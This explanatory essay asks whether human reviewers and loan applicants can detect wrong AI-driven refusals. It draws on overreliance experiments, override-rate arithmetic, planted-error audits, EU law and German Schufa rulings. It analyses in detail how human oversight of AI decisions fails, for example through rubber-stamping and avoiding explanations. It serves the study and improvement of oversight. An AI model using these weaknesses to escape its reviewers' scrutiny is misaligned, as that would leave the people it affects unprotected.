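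An early version of the task may be more informative for organisations that want people to catch errors. The researchers asked pilot participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. Participants often focused on the documents and neglected the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim. A bank that wants to catch wrong refusals might prefer the first design, in which people judged the case from the evidence.

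The documents did not name their sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability. One said they usually sided with the AI when they saw numbers and data "from respectable sources", although they could not know where the numbers came from. Even people who look at the evidence may therefore judge it partly by how reliable it looks.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance is partly a choice. As Casolin and colleagues describe it, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people engaged with explanations more often when good performance earned a higher reward.

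A simple formula can express this trade-off. Checking is worthwhile when

$$c<q\times r\times L$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $r$ is the chance that a check will reveal the mistake, and $L$ is the loss from accepting it. Suppose 20% of the AI's refusals are wrong, a check reveals half of the mistakes, and an undetected mistake later costs the officer an hour of work. Checking is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes per refusal. If the check takes ten minutes, an officer who thinks only about their own time will skip it.

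A good explanation can lower $c$ by pointing to the part of the file that matters, or raise $r$ by making a mistake easier to see. But it can also lower the officer's *estimate* of $q$. If a fluent letter makes the officer think that only 5% of refusals are wrong, checking seems worth only a minute and a half. So the same explanation could make checking easier but less likely. This may be why people given explanations in the fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents, although they may also have found that one document was enough.

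The formula also helps explain why the LSAT explanations might have worked when the puzzle explanations did not. Participants earned the same amount for each correct answer in both experiments, but the LSAT explanations may have been easier to check because readers could compare them directly with a text. This is a guess, because Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking, and the experiments differed in several other ways.

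Other results do not support the simplest version of the theory, that people will catch more errors if explanations are easier to understand. Casolin and colleagues found that people accepted wrong advice more often when they were shown examples that seemed to make the AI's predictions more interpretable. An example can be easy to understand and still leave $r$ at zero if nothing in it would look different when the AI is wrong. Reading such an example more carefully would not help the officer.

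Stronger incentives have a similar limit. A bank could penalise officers for each wrong refusal they miss, which would raise $L$ and give them a reason to spend more time on each file. The penalty would help only if the file contained something that could reveal the mistake. Otherwise, officers would probably overrule more refusals, including those of applicants who would have defaulted.

### Making people decide before they see the advice

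Another approach is to make people commit to their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice, including one in which people decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that participants liked them less. It also cites an experiment in which people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which deciding first improved how well people and AI performed together.

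Agreeing with the AI less often does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose that, in the 100-case example, deciding first makes people follow only 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They catch 10 of the 20 mistakes instead of 8, but they also reject more right advice, so their correct decisions fall from 76 to 74. A bank might accept this lower accuracy if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval.

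Explanations can also fail to help when people decide before seeing the AI's answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved a visual puzzle, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their own answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence increased. The explanation didn't improve accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When it was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change too small to mean much with so few people.

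When the AI disagreed with the students' first answer, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level, and 35.9% of the time if it was at the highest. Committing to an answer therefore protects good judgements only if people are more often right when they feel sure. It may also make an officer who is confidently wrong harder to correct.

Spillner and colleagues had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's 73%. People spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first one. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means they looked less carefully when they and the AI had made the same mistake. In one test case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice,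 87% of people missed an instruction hidden in the explanation.

Recording a first decision does let a bank measure more precisely what the advice changed. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this purpose, which Casolin and colleagues describe:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from a wrong first decision to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first decision and right advice}}$$

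$$\text{Relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first decision and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 20 applicants, and an officer approves 12 of them before seeing its advice. If the officer sticks to 9 of those approvals after seeing it, relative self-reliance is 75%. Without the officer's first decisions, the bank would know only that the officer approved 9 of the 20, not whether the advice changed any decisions.

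Schemmer and colleagues found that feature attributions made people who had started with a wrong answer more likely to accept right advice, but did not significantly change how often people resisted wrong advice.

Neither rate covers the other 8 applicants, whom both the officer and the AI wrongly refused. Deciding first cannot protect them, because the AI's advice only confirms the officer's mistake. If an explanation made the officer notice something wrong and approve one of them, neither rate would change, even though the bank hopes explanations will lead to such corrections. A bank that uses these rates should therefore count these corrections separately.

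## What does it prove that a person reviews the system's decisions?

An organisation that has never run such an experiment can still say that a person reviews what its system does. This could mean that a panel of loan officers read and approved 100 sample refusal letters before release, or that an officer confirms or overrules every refusal while the system is in use.

The panel's approval is evidence that the letters read well and that their reasons seem sensible to lenders. The panel can't catch next year's wrong refusals, because those applicants have not applied yet. An officer who checks each refusal could catch them, so the claim that people correct the system's mistakes depends on how well officers check refusals.

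### What a log of reviews can show

A sign-off shows only that someone pressed a button. A log with times can also rule out careful review. If an officer confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, they spent an average of 18 seconds on each, which is too short to read a loan file. Longer times don't establish that the review was careful, because an officer can have a file open for ten minutes and spend most of that time on something else.

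Organisations may also report an override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. Suppose officers overrule 3% of 1,000 refusals. Two very different situations fit that figure:

| | Careful officer, good system | Careless officer, bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals overruled | 27 | 6 |
| Right refusals overruled | 3 | 24 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
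| Error detection rate | 90% | 3% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 3 | 194 |

The careless officer here overrules 3% of refusals at random. In general, the override rate $o$ depends on three unknowns:

$$o=e\,d+(1-e)\,f$$

Here $e$ is the share of refusals that are wrong, $d$ is the error detection rate, and $f$ is how often officers overrule correct refusals. A bank that knows only $o$ can't work out $d$. If it also knows $e$, it can work out that $d$ is at most $o/e$. Suppose the bank thoroughly rechecks a random sample of refusals and finds that 20% are wrong. Officers who overrule 3% of refusals can have caught at most 15% of the mistakes, even if every override was correct.

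A high override rate isn't reassuring either. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people overrode the AI in almost a third of cases, and most of those overrides were mistakes. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking its decisions.

### Mixing known mistakes into the work

For a stronger test, the bank can mix refusals it knows are wrong into the officers' ordinary queue without telling them which ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

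Suppose the bank plants 50 wrong refusals and officers overrule 20 of them. The error detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The bank could claim that its officers catch some mistakes, but not that they catch most of them.

The 40% catch rate applies to real mistakes only if the planted ones resemble them. Suppose 30 of the 50 files contain a clerical error, such as an extra zero in a debt, and the other 20 are accurate files on people the model wrongly predicts will default. Officers catch 18 of the clerical errors and 2 of the wrong predictions. If four in five of the model's real mistakes are wrong predictions and the rest are clerical errors, the bank should expect officers to catch 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of them, half the rate in the test.

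Realistic cases are hard to find. The bank could use mistakes revealed by complaints, but these are probably easier to spot than the rest because someone has already noticed them. It could also use past borrowers who repaid in full but whom its current model would refuse. However, an officer once approved those borrowers, so their files may look better than those of typical applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

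Invented cases give the bank more control but are less realistic. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, used simulated recommendations and explanations to set the size and direction of the AI's bias. The researchers acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply to real AI, particularly because real AI may be more or less persuasive. A bank that alters a file should therefore run its actual system on it and show officers the resulting explanation.

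The proportion of planted mistakes also matters, because officers who keep finding mistakes may start to look harder. If 2% of ordinary refusals are wrong, adding 50 planted mistakes to about 560 ordinary refusals raises the share of wrong refusals to 10%. To keep it at 3%, the bank would have to spread the 50 among about 4,850 ordinary refusals, which takes much longer but tests officers under nearly normal conditions.

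Officers also need a way to record that they cannot tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to AI hardly ever declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made them follow the AI less and decline more, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. A form that offers only "confirm" and "overrule" would hide this problem, because an officer who has no idea will probably confirm.

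A single accuracy figure can hide a change in the kinds of errors reviewers make. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design that gave people recommendations with one built around weighing hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before they decided, which changed the mix of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A bank that reports only its officers' overall accuracy could miss a shift from wrong approvals to wrong refusals.

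### Officers who would rather not know

Reviewers who have access to explanations might not look at them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part online. They saw pairs of borrowers, one with a predicted default risk below 10% and the other above 90%. They could follow the AI's recommendation about which loan to fund, or override it and approve both.

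In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 only if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially when they knew the explanation might involve race and gender.

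Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that avoidance increased by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies a rise from about 45% to 54%. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so the participants were not just saving time.

The explanations changed some decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward funding both borrowers, a relative increase of 40.6%. If both figures describe the same comparison, the share who did so rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three in four people who learned of the bias still did not override the AI.

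These participants were not professional lenders, and their bonuses were tiny. Their overrides also do not measure how well they caught errors, because approving both loans could be a fair choice even if the AI had predicted the defaults correctly. But the experiment identifies a weakness that a bank could not see from its override rate. Officers whose pay depends on repayment may not open the explanations, and their low override rate would look like confidence in the system.

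According to Infobae, Chan advises organisations not to leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when incentives favour wilful blindness. A bank could require officers to open each explanation and record what they concluded from it. This would work better than just offering the explanation, but officers could still paste in the same sentence every time.

### Persuasive reasons for rejecting a proposal

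Reviewers who do read the explanations may become less likely to correct the system. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, using the first screening round of a real competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community members judged 48 entries. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with those recommendations and written reasons.

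Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, its written reasons made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The reasons had more influence where screeners had fewer facts to check them against. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

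*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners in both AI groups made better decisions than those who worked alone, but the written reasons did not improve the decisions further. The reasons may also have led screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential.

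A newer, more critical version of the research found that AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026). Reasons also reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. The versions differ on whether people given written reasons did better than people without AI, but in both, the reasons made people comply more without improving their decisions. Decisions were judged by how closely they matched an expert panel's verdict, which may not predict which projects would have succeeded.

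The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on objective criteria were more likely to override the recommendation, particularly when the AI gave reasons. They may have noticed weak recommendations by looking closely, or they may have already disagreed and clicked around for support. A bank that logs clicks would face the same uncertainty.

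The researchers had a group without AI for comparison, which an ordinary review log lacks. According to an abstract reproduced by Ethical Psychology, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it. A bank could make the same kind of comparison by hiding the system's decision for a random sample of applications. Suppose officers refuse 70% of the applicants the system refused when its decision is hidden, but 97% when they can see it. Seeing the decision then raises agreement by 27 percentage points. The bank would still need cases where the correct decision is known to find out whether seeing the system's decision makes officers more accurate.

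### How much reviewers differ

Reviewers can also differ widely in how many errors they catch, even when their average detection rate is known. Carragher and Hancock (2022) cite a study in which passport officers decided whether photographs showed the same person. On average, the officers did no better than untrained people, but individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct. An applicant's protection against a mistake would depend heavily on which officer was on duty.

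In a larger study, Dobolyi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgements of facial similarity with those of six automated systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake* (2026) reports that ability varied widely and that the systems agreed most with the people who scored highest.

The study measured agreement, so it does not show how many false matches anyone would catch. But the result is another reason to distrust override rates. If the best reviewers see faces much as the system does, they may overrule it less often than weaker reviewers do, and they may share some of its mistakes. Dobolyi argues that organisations need to measure each person's skill at the task, just as they measure an AI model's.

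Measuring each officer's catch rate takes many more planted mistakes than measuring the group's. If ten officers share 50, each sees only five. Even if an officer sees ten and catches four, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 17% to 69%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor reviewer from a fairly good one.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view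 and contest the decision.

A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every refusal without reviewing it. In their guidance, European data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend.

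Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

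Assessing an individual's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 84%. If both missed the same false matches, together they would still catch only 60%. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum error detection rate.

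### Does human review legitimise bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they fail to protect people and also legitimise flawed algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Yet the policies, in his view, let an agency justify adopting an otherwise unacceptable system on the grounds that a person will check its decisions. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm the system does.

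Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. An agency could provide evidence about oversight with a planted-error test, but not with a promise to keep a "human in the loop."

The many experiments in which people followed wrong advice support Green's premise, but they do not show that oversight always fails. A loan officer who catches 40% of a model's wrong refusals still helps those applicants. The danger Green describes arises when the bank uses that officer's review to justify deploying a worse model. If the bank replaces a model that makes 50 wrong refusals with one that makes 100, the officer leaves 60 uncorrected, 10 more than the better model would make with no review.

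Human review is most likely to help when officers have enough time to read the file and the authority to change the decision. If an officer needs a manager's approval to overrule a refusal but not to confirm one, confirming is easier even when the refusal looks wrong.

Officers also need information that the system does not have. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied loan officers who worked with AI advice in small-business lending. Officers added more value when they used soft information, such as an impression of the owner that is hard to quantify. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's or when they had more information than they could process.

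Officers also need to know how to combine independent information with the explanation. In a second experiment, Chan showed people a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

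After this, the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, even though the explanation should have become more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants would now know that the AI had probably overestimated the risk. The amount rose by 23.7% only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

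## Can the person affected use an explanation to show that a decision was wrong?

If a loan officer misses a wrong refusal, the applicant has to challenge it herself. She knows more about her own finances than the bank does, but she has not seen the model, the file it used or the records of other borrowers. European law entitles her to some of this information and to an explanation, but the explanation may or may not help her prove the bank wrong.

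### What the GDPR entitles her to

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Yet the agency gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good.

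The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. An agency that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

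According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". The judgment helps people understand a decision more than it helps them challenge one. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had said CK should also get the formula, the values assigned to her data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the agency told her. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. CK can demand a truthful explanation, but she may need a regulator or a court to find out whether she has received one. She had won a final ruling in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice decided the case more than five years later.

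Like Article 22, this right applies to fully automated decisions, so the applicant may not have it if an officer meaningfully reviews each refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could cover such cases because its wording does not require full automation. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) quotes the article, which provides for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. But the Act's main duties for credit scoring apply only from December 2027, so someone refused a loan before then cannot count on Article 86.

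### Proving that a score led to the refusal

Some lenders rely on a score from a credit agency, such as Schufa in Germany. An applicant who is refused a loan and wants the agency to explain its score may have to prove that the score led to the refusal, although only the lender knows how it decided.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). The claimants had asked Schufa in 2023 how it calculated their scores. In 2025 an appeal court in Dresden ordered Schufa to tell them more, including how it weighted its criteria. The Federal Court set those orders aside because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had been decisive for anyone's contract.

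The Federal Court has made it easier to prove that a Schufa score was decisive. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants need to show only that Schufa sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at about the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, a guide for people in debt, notes that Schufa can rebut the presumption. It advises applicants to keep the refusal letter, the loan application and a copy of their Schufa data, which can show when Schufa sent a score and to whom.

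The claimants may still not learn how Schufa weighted their data. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that Schufa's 2023 replies, which contained tables of scores and probabilities, would not satisfy the right to an explanation if the claimants have that right. The Dresden court must now decide how far the right extends, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*. In a similar case in April 2025, a regional court in Bayreuth ruled that an agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025).

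Germany has also changed its law on scoring, effective 20 November 2026. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the new law requires Schufa to explain its calculations even to people who have not lost a loan or a tenancy. Courts have not yet ruled on this interpretation.

None of these rules determines whether a score was right. The Federal Court's presumption helps an applicant show that her score caused the refusal, and the explanation she then gets describes how Schufa calculated the score. To get the refusal reversed, she still has to show that it was a mistake.

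### Three decisions that can differ

Whether a decision is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König judge a bank's lending decisions by the bank's own standard. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen how much risk to accept. In their running example, the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of not repaying is above 25%.

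They then distinguish the decision the bank made from two decisions it could have made:

| Decision | What determines it |
|---|---|
| The decision the true facts call for, $d^*$ | Whether this applicant would in fact repay |
| The decision her correct data warrant, $d(x)$ | Whether the true chance of repayment, among people with her correct data $x$, passes the bank's threshold |
| The decision made, $\hat d(\tilde x)$ | Whether the model's estimate, based on the data on file $\tilde x$, passes the threshold |

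A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would have repaid, that is, if $\hat d(\tilde x)\neq d^*$. It is *epistemically contestable* if her correct data warranted approval, that is, if $\hat d(\tilde x)\neq d(x)$.

Suppose 60% of people whose data match her correct data repay their loans. Her data then justify the refusal, even if she would have repaid. If 80% repay, the bank should have approved the loan under its own rule, even if she would have defaulted. Nobody can know at the time of the decision whether she will repay, so in practice she has to argue about what the evidence justifies.

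Contesting a decision differs from *recourse*, which means finding out what to change to get a different decision next time. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and might ask for a smaller loan, while one who contests the refusal wants the bank to approve the original request.

### Why an odd explanation is not proof

An explanation that looks absurd may seem to prove that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German Credit data, where a decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved one of 1,382 marks. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

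Most people would agree that the two requests deserve the same answer. If so, one of the model's two answers is wrong, but it could be either. The bank could reply that the refusal was right and that approving the larger loan would have been the mistake.

The researchers prove that this problem is general, even when the applicant's intuition is correct. They examine three kinds of explanation, each paired with an intuition that might conflict with it:

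- A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision.
- LIME can conflict with the intuition that more of a good thing, such as income, should not count against someone.
- An *anchor*, which is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases, can conflict with the intuition that some other fact is reason enough for the opposite decision.

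A simple model shows how each conflict can arise when the decision is right. Suppose applicants have a single feature between 0 and 1, and their chance of repaying equals that number. The bank wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model instead estimates the chance as $2x$ below 0.5 and $2-2x$ above it, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The table adapts the researchers' counterexamples:

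| Applicant | Explanation | Correct intuition | Nearby error | Decision on this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, refused | Counterfactual: approved at 0.26 | 0.20 and 0.26 deserve the same decision | The approval at 0.26 | Right |
| 0.60, approved | LIME: a higher value lowers the estimate | A higher value should raise it | The estimate at 0.60, which is 0.80 | Right |
| 0.55, approved | Anchor: everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved | Anyone below 0.5 should be refused | The approval at 0.49 | Right |

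The LIME conflict proves the least. It shows that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, but no decision within 0.1 of the applicant is wrong. It shows even that inaccuracy only if LIME fits the model closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variation it attributes to the feature. Otherwise, LIME itself could be causing the conflict.

The anchor argument has an exception. The intuition concerns people below 0.5, so it does not cover the applicant at 0.55 in the table. Suppose instead that large savings really are reason enough to approve a loan, and that the refused applicant has them. The refusal is then wrong, but she can show this from her savings and the refusal letter, without the anchor.

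Douglas argues that explanations of complex models are only approximations and therefore give people no reliable basis for overturning unfair decisions. He would limit fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret. That would remove errors of approximation, but an applicant could know exactly how the model behaves and still not know whether it was right about her. The table shows such a case, since both LIME and the anchor describe the model perfectly in the applicant's neighbourhood.

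These proofs show only that the error might lie elsewhere. An odd explanation can still be evidence that the decision was wrong, especially if the applicant can find out more. If the tree approved every request from 1,200 to 1,500 marks except hers, the refusal would look like the mistake. But the 38-mark case is weak evidence of how often good models behave this way, because the researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and deliberately let the tree overfit its training data. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

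### Wrong data about her

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they say warrant reversing a decision. The most convincing is a mistake in a loan applicant's file. Suppose she asked for a 24-month loan but the bank recorded 48 months. If the model predicts a 70% risk for 48 months and a 20% risk for 24, correcting the file turns the refusal into an approval.

This argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected application. The bank can hardly dispute that assumption, because it would have to question the model it used to refuse her.

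To make the argument, the applicant needs the data the bank used and a way to find out what the model would have decided on the correct data. The Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that Article 15 gives people access to their data so that they can check it, separately from the right to an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs, and argue that the right to an explanation may already include it. The judgment supports this argument only in part, because an agency that tells someone how different data would have changed the result can choose the examples itself.

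An explanation is a less reliable way to find a mistake than the full record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, gives the example of a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have secured the mortgage, she can calculate her real ratio and spot the error. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which would not reveal the error. If she could see the full record, she could check every entry.

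### Facts the model left out

The data can also be correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a much better-paid job, but the application form had no place to say so. If 60% of people with her recorded data repay, the bank was right to refuse her based on that data. If 90% of those who also have such a contract repay, the bank should approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like this contract *overruling evidence*.

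Their argument rests on the principle that a decision should take account of all the available evidence. The right to express a view under Article 22 of the GDPR gives this principle some support. In practice, the bank's model never used information about job contracts, so the bank has no figure for applicants who have them, and the applicant has to persuade someone that her contract matters enough to change the decision.

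The researchers also offer a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes, on average, when they use more evidence. The proof works for a 50% threshold but not for this bank's. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants with the same data repay. The bank approves all 100 and makes 20 bad loans. It then learns a new fact that divides them into two groups of 50, in which 90% and 70% repay. It approves the first group and refuses the second, so it makes 5 bad loans and 35 wrong refusals, for a total of 40 mistakes instead of 20.

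The bank is still better off. A 75% threshold makes sense if a bad loan costs three times as much as a wrong refusal, and on that scale the bank's losses fall from 60 to 50. The principle therefore holds if mistakes are weighted by their cost to the bank, but it does not guarantee fewer wrong refusals. A general policy of collecting more evidence could lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid, though this doesn't weaken the case of an applicant whose own evidence is favourable.

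### Conflicting predictions

Equally accurate models can produce different explanations for a decision, and they can also produce different decisions about the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random seed, and has no reason to prefer any of them. Sixty would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve her. One of the two answers is what her data warrant, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong:

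$$P(\text{wrong})\ \geq\ \min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

The applicant can use this to argue that her refusal depended partly on luck, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If her data warrant a refusal, the 40 models that would approve her are wrong, and the bank happened to choose one of the other 60. The formula also gives 40% for someone the bank approved but 40 of the models would have refused, so a bank that reversed refusals because of this figure would need a reason not to reverse approvals too. It may have one, such as a view that wrong refusals do more harm, but that is a choice about whom to favour when the evidence is unclear.

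Conflicting predictions therefore seem a better reason to reconsider an application than to approve it automatically. An officer could ask for more information, or the bank could decide in advance to resolve close cases in the applicant's favour.

Agreement between the models would not prove that the refusal was right. All 100 could be wrong because of a shared flaw in the training data, and the lower bound would still be zero. Testing only a few models also tends to understate disagreement. If equally accurate models are split evenly, the smaller side in a random sample of five will average about 31%, although its true share is 50%. A bank could understate disagreement further by choosing models that agree, so the researchers want it to draw them at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

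Models are more likely to disagree about applicants whose predicted risk is close to the bank's threshold. A slightly different model might approve an applicant with a predicted risk of 26%, which is just over the threshold. The applicant in the German example had a predicted risk of 70%, so another model would have to predict a risk at least 45 points lower to approve the applicant.

This is also the evidence she is least likely to get. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should learn how uncertain a decision was, and point to a recital in the GDPR that calls for measures to minimise errors. But Article 15 does not mention alternative models, and the Court of Justice did not discuss them in CK's case. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that training several models that all meet fairness and accountability standards could be demanding.

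### What counterfactuals can still do

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by showing which variables had contributed. Huang and Grote defend a limited version of this claim. They distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to start a review, and ask only whether counterfactuals can provide enough to start a review.

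By that standard, the 38-mark counterfactual is useful because it gives the bank a good reason to review the case, though it does not prove that the refusal was wrong. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision.

Counterfactuals are strongest when a decision depends on something the bank must not consider. Suppose the model refuses a woman's application but would have approved the same application from a man. That shows directly that the decision depended on her sex, whatever the model does in other cases, and she doesn't have to prove she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such cases aside because they examine only whether a decision meets the bank's own standards of evidence.

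The test can still miss discrimination. The model in the German example does not use the applicant's sex, so changing it cannot change the decision, even if other entries act as substitutes for it. Prohibited characteristics can also matter in combination. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who would have got an interview if they had been a white man, but not if they had only been white or only been a man. Checking every combination takes 7 tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

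Sometimes the applicant also has to supply facts that no counterfactual contains. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, challenged employers who had screened him out with personality tests. He could use a counterfactual to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition had affected the result and did not affect his ability to do the job.

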